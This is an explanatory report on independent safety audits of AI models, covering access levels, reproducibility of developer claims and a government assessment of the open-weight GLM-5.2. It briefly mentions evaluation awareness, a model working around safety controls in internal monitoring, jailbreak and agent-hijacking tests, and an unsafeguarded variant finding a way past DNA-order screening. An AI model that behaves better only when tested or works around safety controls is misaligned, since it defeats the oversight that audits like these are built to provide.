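# Independent safety audits of AI models, and how claims their developers did not publish are checked

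## What an independent audit is and what it can check

An independent safety audit is a test of an AI model, or of its developer's statements about the model, by people who do not work for the developer. Nonprofit organisations, consulting firms, academics and private individuals carry out such audits. Governments also take part. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has nine countries and the European Union as members, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Outside auditors are in demand because the company that sells a model often does most of the testing itself. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

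Anthropic reports in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of requests that violated the company's usage policy, give or take 0.29 points. An outsider couldn't check this figure by typing harmful requests into the chat window and counting the refusals, because her prompts would differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic also looked at one answer per request, in English only, and got 98.45% with the model's standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking. To check the figure, the outsider would need Anthropic's prompts, settings and rule for separating harmless answers from harmful ones. Most readers take the figure to mean that the model refuses harmful requests, and checking that would require other tests, with long conversations, other languages and users who try to trick the model.

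The idea of auditing such statements is older than ChatGPT. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders often could not tell whether the organisations kept to them. The paper, some of whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements that could be false and that evidence can make more or less likely. The first of its ten recommendations concerned third-party auditing as an alternative to self-assessment. Auditors would get secured access to private information and report whether a developer's claims were accurate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems yet, and they left open who would pay.

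### Terms

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses "evaluation" to mean the complete process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions, the tasks and the grading. An audit may include evaluations, or it may consist of reading a company's files. Audits often check a developer claim, which is a statement by the maker about what a model can do, what it refuses or how the company tested it. Examples are the 98.76% figure and Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's statement is harder to check because it depends on how hard the company looked.

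Developers make many of these claims in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Developers also revise these cards after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had run them with a faulty setup. Auditors therefore have to note which version of a claim they tested.

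A model's configuration is everything that affects a result other than its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. It includes the host, the numerical precision, the reasoning and sampling settings, the filters, and the system prompt, which is the standing text an operator places before a conversation. Whether a model refuses a request depends partly on where someone makes it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet Fable blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos lets vetted users make. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai, improved the handling of harmful requests.

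OpenAI ran its main refusal tests for Astra without system-level safeguards, which are the filters and classifiers placed around a model. The scores therefore reflect only model-level safeguards, the refusals trained into the model itself. The tests used difficult prompts representative of OpenAI's production data, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3. Each tester chooses the configuration, so two testers can get different results from what looks like the same model.

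A harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and records its answers. It can affect a score as much as the model does. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Either score would mislead a reader who did not know which harness was used.

Many tests produce too many answers for people to grade, so testers use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. Judges make mistakes on borderline cases. One judge may pass an answer that opens with a refusal and then supplies half the recipe, while another fails it. This is one reason to keep a log, the stored record of each prompt, answer and score. Readers who have only the final percentage must trust the judge, but with the log they can find that answer and score it again, which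 is the least thorough way to reproduce a test.

### Four meanings of "independent"

An independent auditor is, at a minimum, not employed by the developer. Her independence also depends on who pays her, who decides what she may see and for how long, and who controls what the public gets to read. She can be independent in one of these respects but not in another.

One example is SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks and publishes its rules. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. It asks companies to cover its costs for some engagements and takes no money for others, and it refuses funding that depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication and may mark confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio is therefore fairly independent in employment and publication,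 while its financial independence varies by engagement.

A developer can limit what an audit finds, without editing the findings, by restricting the evaluator's access to the model, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's assessment of Astra. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up getting only four. Under AEF-1, the standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluators that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

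Evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have employee-like access inside Anthropic, but another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI lab staff, and that some of the people on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

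An outsider who downloads an open-weight model and pays for her own computing is independent in all four senses, but she knows very little about how the developer tested it. The developer controls most deeper access and can refuse it next time. Auditors who are completely separate from the companies are also hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

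An audit can still be independent if some details are withheld. A paper by Canada's AI safety institute, summarised by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but accepts secrecy for hazardous datasets and insights into jailbreaks. The important questions are who decides what to withhold and whether the omission is disclosed in the published report.

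### What each depth of access can test

| What the outsider has | Claims within reach | A question still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether a claim exists, states its conditions and fits the developer's other statements | Whether the reported number is right |
| The public interface | How the finished product answers | What the model could do without its filters |
| Downloaded weights | What the model refuses by itself, and how easily users can undo that | How the developer's own hosted service behaves |
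| A version with safeguards off | What the model is able to do | How well the released product blocks misuse |
| Internal records | How the developer tested and monitored the model | Whether the records are complete |

An auditor can have what one of these rows describes without having the rest. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate. It calls access "black-box" when a tester can only send prompts and read the replies, "grey-box" when she can see some of the internals or fine-tune the model (train it further on her own data), and "white-box" when she has all of the internals. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has white-box access but may have no internal information from the developer, and a reviewer who has a company's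 test files may never have run the model.

Auditors can use documents to find claims too vague to test and to catch bad comparisons. For instance, OpenAI cautions that safety scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with Astra's because its policies, graders and datasets change. A difference in refusal rates between two cards would therefore reflect changes in the test as well as in the model.

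A tester can run a real test through the public interface, within limits. If Opus 4.1's harmless rate is 98.76%, a tester who sends 100 prompts of the same difficulty should expect about one harmful answer, and has a 29% chance of seeing none. She needs thousands of prompts to estimate a rate that high precisely, and limits on how fast users may send requests can prevent her from sending that many, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The filters around the product also hide what the model can do. She can start only after release, when the model may already be causing harm.

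She avoids these obstacles if she has the weights on her own machine. She can send as many prompts as she can pay for, and no one else will change the model while she is testing it. She can fine-tune it to see whether it still refuses the same requests, as any malicious user could. She can also intervene on the model's activations, its internal states while it processes a prompt. Fine-tuning and activation interventions can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting misses entirely, according to research that Charnock and colleagues review.

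To check claims about what a closed model can do, auditors need a version with its safeguards switched off, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the task. When SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had disabled the biological content filter on both, and the model beat every expert human score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. For a later model, SecureBio had access to both a launch candidate and a variant it labels "railfree". SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the railfree variant found a way past certain systems for screening DNA orders, though a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient to carry out. Tests of the safeguarded product alone might have missed that ability.

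Auditors cannot check some claims by prompting the model, because the claims concern events inside the company. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored internally. OpenAI states that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Checking either claim requires the company's records. Charnock and colleagues distinguish degrees of disclosure, which range from a yes-or-no assurance that the company's own results do not contradict the auditor's to full reports and transcripts, which would let the auditor spot a wrong method herself.

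Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words, let a tester estimate behaviour without drawing thousands of samples, but they can also reveal details of the model's architecture. A version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests could help an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can keep the weights on their own servers, use confidentiality agreements and host auditors on site. That seems reasonable, though much of their evidence comes from practice in other industries, and they concede that the privacy-preserving tools needed for the deepest access are still too inefficient for large-scale use.

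Models increasingly say that they recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave better as a result. This is an obstacle at every depth of testing. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where models believe no one is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results can still be very meaningful, but that it is very difficult to learn much from them beyond the settings of the test.

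### Checking the developer's tests, or bringing new ones

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside work on safety claims into confirmatory assessments, which review what the developer did, and robustness assessments, which apply methods the developer did not use.

A confirmatory assessor can repeat the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring, which may expose coding errors or a score that changes greatly with small changes in wording. This requires a nearly identical version of the model and thorough documentation, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that both are often hard to get. The assessor can instead review the test's method, such as whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, but this will not reveal mistakes that arise when the test runs. A third option is to check the reasoning from results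 to conclusion for gaps, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. However, the documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in use.

Outsiders can assess a model's robustness through open-ended testing, in which they run evaluations of their own design, or adversarial testing, in which they try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Open-ended testing needs a representative version of the model and sometimes one with limited safety training, while adversarial testing needs realistic safeguards. Both depend heavily on the testers' skill, and even a strong team can miss an attack that someone finds after release.

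In a confirmatory audit of the 98.76% figure, auditors would rerun Anthropic's prompts and consider whether single English requests are a fair measure of refusal. In a robustness audit, they would write new prompts and continue the conversation beyond the first request. The first audit could confirm the figure and the second could still find serious failures. Results for single requests and longer conversations can differ. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but in longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

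The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) describe the Forum as an "industry-supported non-profit" that draws on its member firms' expertise, and its account of auditing reflects their position. The comments leave the timing and depth of an assessment largely to the developer and recommend giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. They also allow an open-ended assessment to involve a company's own staff, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. A review by the developer's own employees is not an independent audit, though it may well be useful.

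## What developers leave unpublished: a check of 61 public claims

An auditor can repeat a developer's test only if the developer has described it fully enough. *From Claim to Check* (2026), a paper by Archie Chaudhury presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how often developers do so, using 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information that came with it, and scored the claims on a six-field reproducibility rubric. Only 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

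The most common problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and missing access to something the test depended on. A company that says its model "rarely" helps with weapons can give a rate and define "help". A company that gives the rate but omits the number of attempts can add that number. Both repairs take little work and reveal nothing dangerous. Missing access is harder to fix, because the prompts may be hazardous or the company may never share the tested version of the model. Even a clearly written claim of this kind can't be verified unless the company gives an outsider access.

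### One claim, field by field

Anthropic's figure of 98.76% harmless responses for Claude Opus 4.1 is a fairly careful claim, but it still falls short. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of papers about tests for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), has a codebook that can be used to score it. The codebook is separate from Chaudhury's rubric but also works field by field, marking each field as disclosed, partial or absent. Six of its rules apply to this figure.

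A claim gets full marks for the test's version only if it gives a release tag, version string or similar identifier. Anthropic used its own requests, which outsiders don't have, so there is no release to look up. For the test's size, the codebook requires a number of items or a statement that the tester used the full set. Anthropic's headline figure comes without a count. Its margin of error, 0.29 points, implies roughly 1,500 graded answers if it is one standard error, but nearer 5,600 if it is a 95% confidence interval.

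The claim does better on sampling, where the codebook covers the method and the number of attempts per task. Anthropic used a single answer per request and gave separate scores for the two thinking settings, so the claim gets at least partial credit. The headline figure gets no credit on the other three fields, which are an identifier for the exact software environment (a prose description does not count), the tokens, dollars or time used, and a breakdown of failures by category, with counts, traced to individual tasks. With that breakdown, a reader could see whether the 1.24% of harmful answers clustered in one subject, such as drugs, or were spread evenly.

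Some of these six fields matter little for a refusal test. Cost, for example, is important when an agent works for hours but almost irrelevant when a model answers one question. None of the fields covers the rule for calling an answer harmless, which matters much more.

### How much weight the 21% can bear

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the sample is small. If the 61 claims were a random draw from all such claims, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 33%. The real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same document tend to share its strengths and faults. The audit also covers only about five claims per developer, too few to rank companies.

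The result also depends on which claims an auditor picks. An auditor who picks scores on public benchmarks will find more verifiable claims than one who picks general assurances about safety. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Most claims in both studies fell short of the top rating, though the studies measure different things, since a claim can have good support without enough detail for anyone to rerun the test.

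Scorers may also disagree when wording is ambiguous or a description is incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a similar audit, examines what developers disclose about monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. Two of its authors consulted outside researchers and assigned scores from 1 to 5, but they defined only the two end points and did not measure how far independent scorers would agree. They list both gaps as limitations. The literature review behind *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) was stricter. Two reviewers independently coded 730 recommendations, and their agreement on the simpler categories was at least 0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

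The 21% counts claims that come with enough information, on paper, to be checked. Someone still has to run the tests to learn whether the information suffices and the numbers are right. An undocumented claim can also be true. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared its scores with the companies' own. For seven models, including Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, the two scores differed by no more than one standard error. xAI reported 87.5% for Grok 4 and Epoch got 87%. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch got 84.8%.

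Missing settings are therefore weak evidence that a company has inflated its scores. Epoch warns that it compared only one model per company, on one benchmark. More importantly, outsiders can obtain and run the GPQA questions but not a private set of harmful requests, so the reassuring result doesn't apply to the refusal rate.

### The same gap in a database of 100,000 results

Reuel and colleagues studied disclosure on a much larger scale by using software for most of the reading. Their Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, cover 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper). The software collects scores from leaderboards, evaluation programs and volunteers, and matches different names for the same model. It also separates each claim into its parts, identifying "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", for example, as an accuracy score on the advanced section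 of a set called MATH-500.

For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the software looks for the minimum settings needed to rerun the test: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, it also looks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent test lacked both the plan and the limits.

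Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' contained 0.0%.

The project also scores how completely each benchmark is documented, using 28 fields such as purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields.

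Some of these gaps come from the database itself. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record, so the rest had little chance of a high score. The project itself introduced one of the fields that nobody had filled in, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained. A developer who states the temperature in the appendix of a PDF gets no credit until someone transfers it to the database. Reuel and colleagues argue that any platform using the same sources would show the same gaps. That is probably true, but developers may still have published the settings elsewhere. The reproducibility check ignores random seeds and hardware, so a result that passes may still be impossible to repeat exactly.

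Developers could supply much of the missing information without running new tests. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, asks them to disclose settings such as the reasoning budget, harness version and number of attempts, and lets them correct wrong entries.

Also, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Agreement looks worse here than in Epoch's comparison, but the threshold makes no allowance for chance, and the organisations may have used different settings.

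Developers were the only source of results for just 0.8% of public safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks. However, a database built largely from leaderboards can easily miss a company's in-house refusal test, which is not a public benchmark.

### Kinds of missing evidence

Some evidence is missing because nobody ran the test, as when SecureBio cut back its assessment of GPT-6 Astra for lack of time. Sometimes the developer lacks the material it needs for a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 system card in which OpenAI acknowledged that classified information and restricted data limited what it could evaluate. Such an admission is useful because it tells readers not to treat the absence of a result as a favorable one.

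Developers keep the results of other tests private. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have shown the evaluator METR evidence that they did not publish. Readers cannot tell an undisclosed test from one that was never run. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without safety results, one sentence in the model's documentation could have told readers whether the company had run any safety tests.

A company may also publish results for a model but none specific to the products it builds on that model. A refusal rate measured in a chat window is weak evidence of how an agent that can open a browser and spend money will behave. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four agents in an index compiled by researchers had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

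Evaluation Cards counts results reported without prompts or settings. A comparison of reports on chemical and biological risks suggests that companies could often publish more than they do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each contained useful details missing from the other two. If one company can safely publish a detail about a biological test, its competitors need a specific reason for leaving it out.

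A developer may describe a test fully without explaining what the score means. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes this complaint and calls for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what result would change their minds. Without that explanation, a reader could reproduce a score on a biology test exactly and still not know why the company considers that score safe.

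Outside auditors also leave information out of their reports. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on nine elements, giving 2 for a full description, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The average score was 0.86. The reports scored highest for describing their limitations (1.30) and what the testers evaluated (1.25). They scored low for describing the testers' access and resources (0.35), and lowest for describing how the developer or sponsor had chosen and paid the testers (0.15). All seven reports by METR, UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research scored zero on this last element.

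These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report could get full marks for review by stating that no one had reviewed it and explaining why. Disclosure also varied within companies. The average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that company policy alone does not explain the gaps. Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a standard section in which auditors would give this information along with their assumptions and reasons.

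Redaction removes evidence from a document but can leave a visible mark where it was. Staufer and colleagues recommend it for sensitive details, and SecureBio permits it in its reports. Readers can see from a blacked-out paragraph that something is missing and roughly what it concerned, but if someone deletes the paragraph without a trace, the report looks complete.

Finally, a developer may publish its report after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card in April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Outsiders could check both cards once they were published, but by then people had been using the models for weeks, and nobody could have objected to a weak test before the release.

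Google now publishes much more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that Google has disclosed detailed results on how well a monitor can follow the written reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026. xAI has published and updated a safety framework, a document that sets out the risks a company tests for and how it will respond to them. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on whether its models can carry out AI research. It also found no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a release decision.

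### How the AI Safety Index scores companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

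| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | No |

Risk assessment is the domain closest to audits. Its six indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and independent review of the company's own evaluations. OpenAI leads narrowly because it has a broader set of evaluations and works with various outside testers. No company gets better than a C+.

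Two of the ten indicators in the information-sharing grade concern whether a company publishes its system prompts and its specification of how a model should behave. Others concern whether the company has endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, how it lobbies on AI regulation, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The grade therefore doesn't measure how many safety claims outsiders can check, since a company that published every prompt and log from its safety tests could still lose marks for its lobbying or for not endorsing the statement.

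The institute publishes the evidence its experts saw, so readers can dispute the facts behind a grade. But it keeps the individual grades confidential, and each expert chose their own weights, so an outsider can't recalculate Anthropic's 2.66 or find out whether the experts disagreed widely about xAI. By the standard Chaudhury applies to developers, the grades would be hard to verify. They are most useful as a summary of informed opinion, especially where the differences are large, while a gap as small as the one between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is meaningless.

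### Which reasons for secrecy apply to an auditor

Developers can argue that publishing some information would make misuse easier. A set of biological test questions with correct answers could help someone make a weapon, and a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone steal a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the American government. On protecting model weights from theft, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Outsiders therefore have almost no evidence for judging these protections, though the 11 companies may still have good security, since a careful company might well say little about it in public. A vetted auditor could inspect the defences under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion without the details.

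Contamination is another reason to keep test questions private. Once questions are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then answer from memory. This justifies withholding questions that are still in use from the public, but a company can publish the number of questions, how it graded the answers and a few retired examples. Contamination is little reason to withhold the questions from an auditor who keeps her copy secure.

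Trade secrecy gives a company more reason to withhold log-probabilities than the number of attempts in a refusal test, which reveals very little. A company may reasonably object to an auditor who also works for a competitor, but the remedy is to find a different auditor. The Frontier Model Forum's rule of giving assessors only the minimum information necessary is workable if the auditor has a say in what is necessary. If the developer decides alone, it can withhold the record that would contradict its claim.

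Expense is a real obstacle to running more tests, and to audits as well, because a company's staff must prepare the access and answer questions. But it is a poor excuse for not describing tests a company has already run. Reuel and colleagues point out that filling in new forms duplicates work and that such documentation has rarely caught on, so they extract the information automatically. The author at AI Lab Watch thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results, but concedes that getting a model to show its full abilities takes more resources.

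Companies also have a motive to withhold unfavourable results, though they are unlikely to give it as a reason. Staufer and colleagues note that developers have a vested interest in favourable results and strong incentives to influence how auditors report them. A reader who sees only that a result is missing can't tell whether publishing it would have been dangerous or merely embarrassing. Brundage (2026) accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential, but still argues for the secure access that he and his colleagues proposed in 2020. A developer that won't show the withheld material even to an auditor should make a narrower claim that its published evidence can support.

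## GLM-5.2: outside tests of a model released without safety results

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026. It documented the model's coding skills fairly carefully but published nothing comparable about safety. The model card, on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page, lists time limits, output lengths and the judge model for several benchmarks, and names three outside groups that ran coding tests themselves.

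The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, supplied much of what was missing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, but CAISI released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The document gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of July 17, so at least that line was edited after the cover date.

In each of four areas, CAISI set the developer's own results beside what it found:

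| Area | What Z.ai reported | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | The strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release, similar to GPT-5.2; well below Opus 4.6 on a private software test |
| Cyber capability | No results | Similar to Opus 4.6, below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
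| Agent security | No results | No successful hijacking by public attacks; probably more robust than other open-weight models |
| Safeguards | No results | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but no exploit-development tasks; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models |

Z.ai may have tested the last three areas without publishing the results. But a business deciding in June whether to let GLM-5.2 read its email had no figures from the developer on whether a malicious message could take control of the model.

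### Setting up the model and checking the setup

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's or another company's service, so no host could change the model or add a filter during the tests. The results therefore describe the weights, and CAISI warns that results from a hosted service could differ, especially on security and safeguards.

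The weights came in more than one numerical precision. The FP8 version stores each number in 8 bits and the FP16 version uses 16, so FP8 needs about half the memory but may lose some accuracy. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, judging by a listing on OpenRouter, a site that passes requests on to companies that host models. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for the other settings, including the temperature, system prompt and answer length, and set the model's thinking to maximum.

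Before relying on this setup, CAISI reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems. Without this check, a low score on the hacking tests could have meant that the model was weak, or that the testers had cut its answers short, sent prompts in the wrong format or lost accuracy by using the 8-bit version. A serious testing error would probably have lowered the GPQA and AIME scores too, so matching them gave CAISI better grounds to trust its copy on tests for which Z.ai had published no results. The match also makes it harder for Z.ai to object that a foreign agency tested a broken model.

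The check has limits. CAISI reports that it reproduced the developer's scores but does not print them beside its own. Its GPQA score was 91.4%, with a standard error of 2.0 points, so a fault that lowered the score by two points could have gone unnoticed. Both tests also consist of questions with short answers, so they would not reveal a fault in how a harness passes command results back to the model over hundreds of steps, as the hacking tests require.

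A later figure from Z.ai offers a rough check on one of those longer tests. Jessie (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity*, an article for the model reseller EvoLink, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 in Z.ai's August results on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known software flaws. CAISI had measured 21.4, with a standard error of 0.9. The gap is too large to attribute to chance in CAISI's measurement alone. Differences in the harness or budget are a likely cause, since CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Both figures are far below the 38.1 that CAISI measured for Opus 4.8.

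In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. On OTIS-AIME 2025, one of the three mathematics sets, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% with the prompt and Opus 4.8 got 97.1%, so without the prompt GLM-5.2 would have scored lower than Opus 4.8. An auditor who hadn't read Z.ai's documentation could have unknowingly underestimated the model. CAISI doesn't explain the effect. The prompt contains no mathematics, but it may have made the final answer easier for the grader to find, or it may match a layout that the model learned in training. CAISI also doesn't say whether the other models got the same prompt.

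### The scores, and a coding claim that half survived

These are the main capability scores from CAISI, in percent, with one standard error:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | not available | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
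| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

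GLM-5.2 is close to the leading closed models on short-answer questions but well behind them on software and hacking tasks. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, was even further ahead, scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench and 80.1% on PortBench.

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the three closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The refusals trained into each model stayed in place.

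Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it probably was, but defined "coding" to include hacking tasks as well as software engineering. The definition matters because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too close to tell apart on the two software tests in the table, with DeepSeek slightly ahead on one. GLM-5.2's advantage is clearer on hacking puzzles, but CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score on those from a subset of the tasks.

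Z.ai had also placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. CAISI disputed this because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Because it is private, the models are unlikely to have seen its tasks in training, but it covers only one kind of programming. CAISI also capped the number of tokens models could use, which doesn't guarantee that they used similar amounts, so its test only approximates Z.ai's comparison. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public benchmark, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points. CAISI's scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', but that would not explain a gap between two models it tested itself. The evidence is against Z.ai's comparison, though a test at equal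 token use would be more conclusive.

### Turning many scores into one

From these results, CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It compared the models using item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together.

Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

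pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

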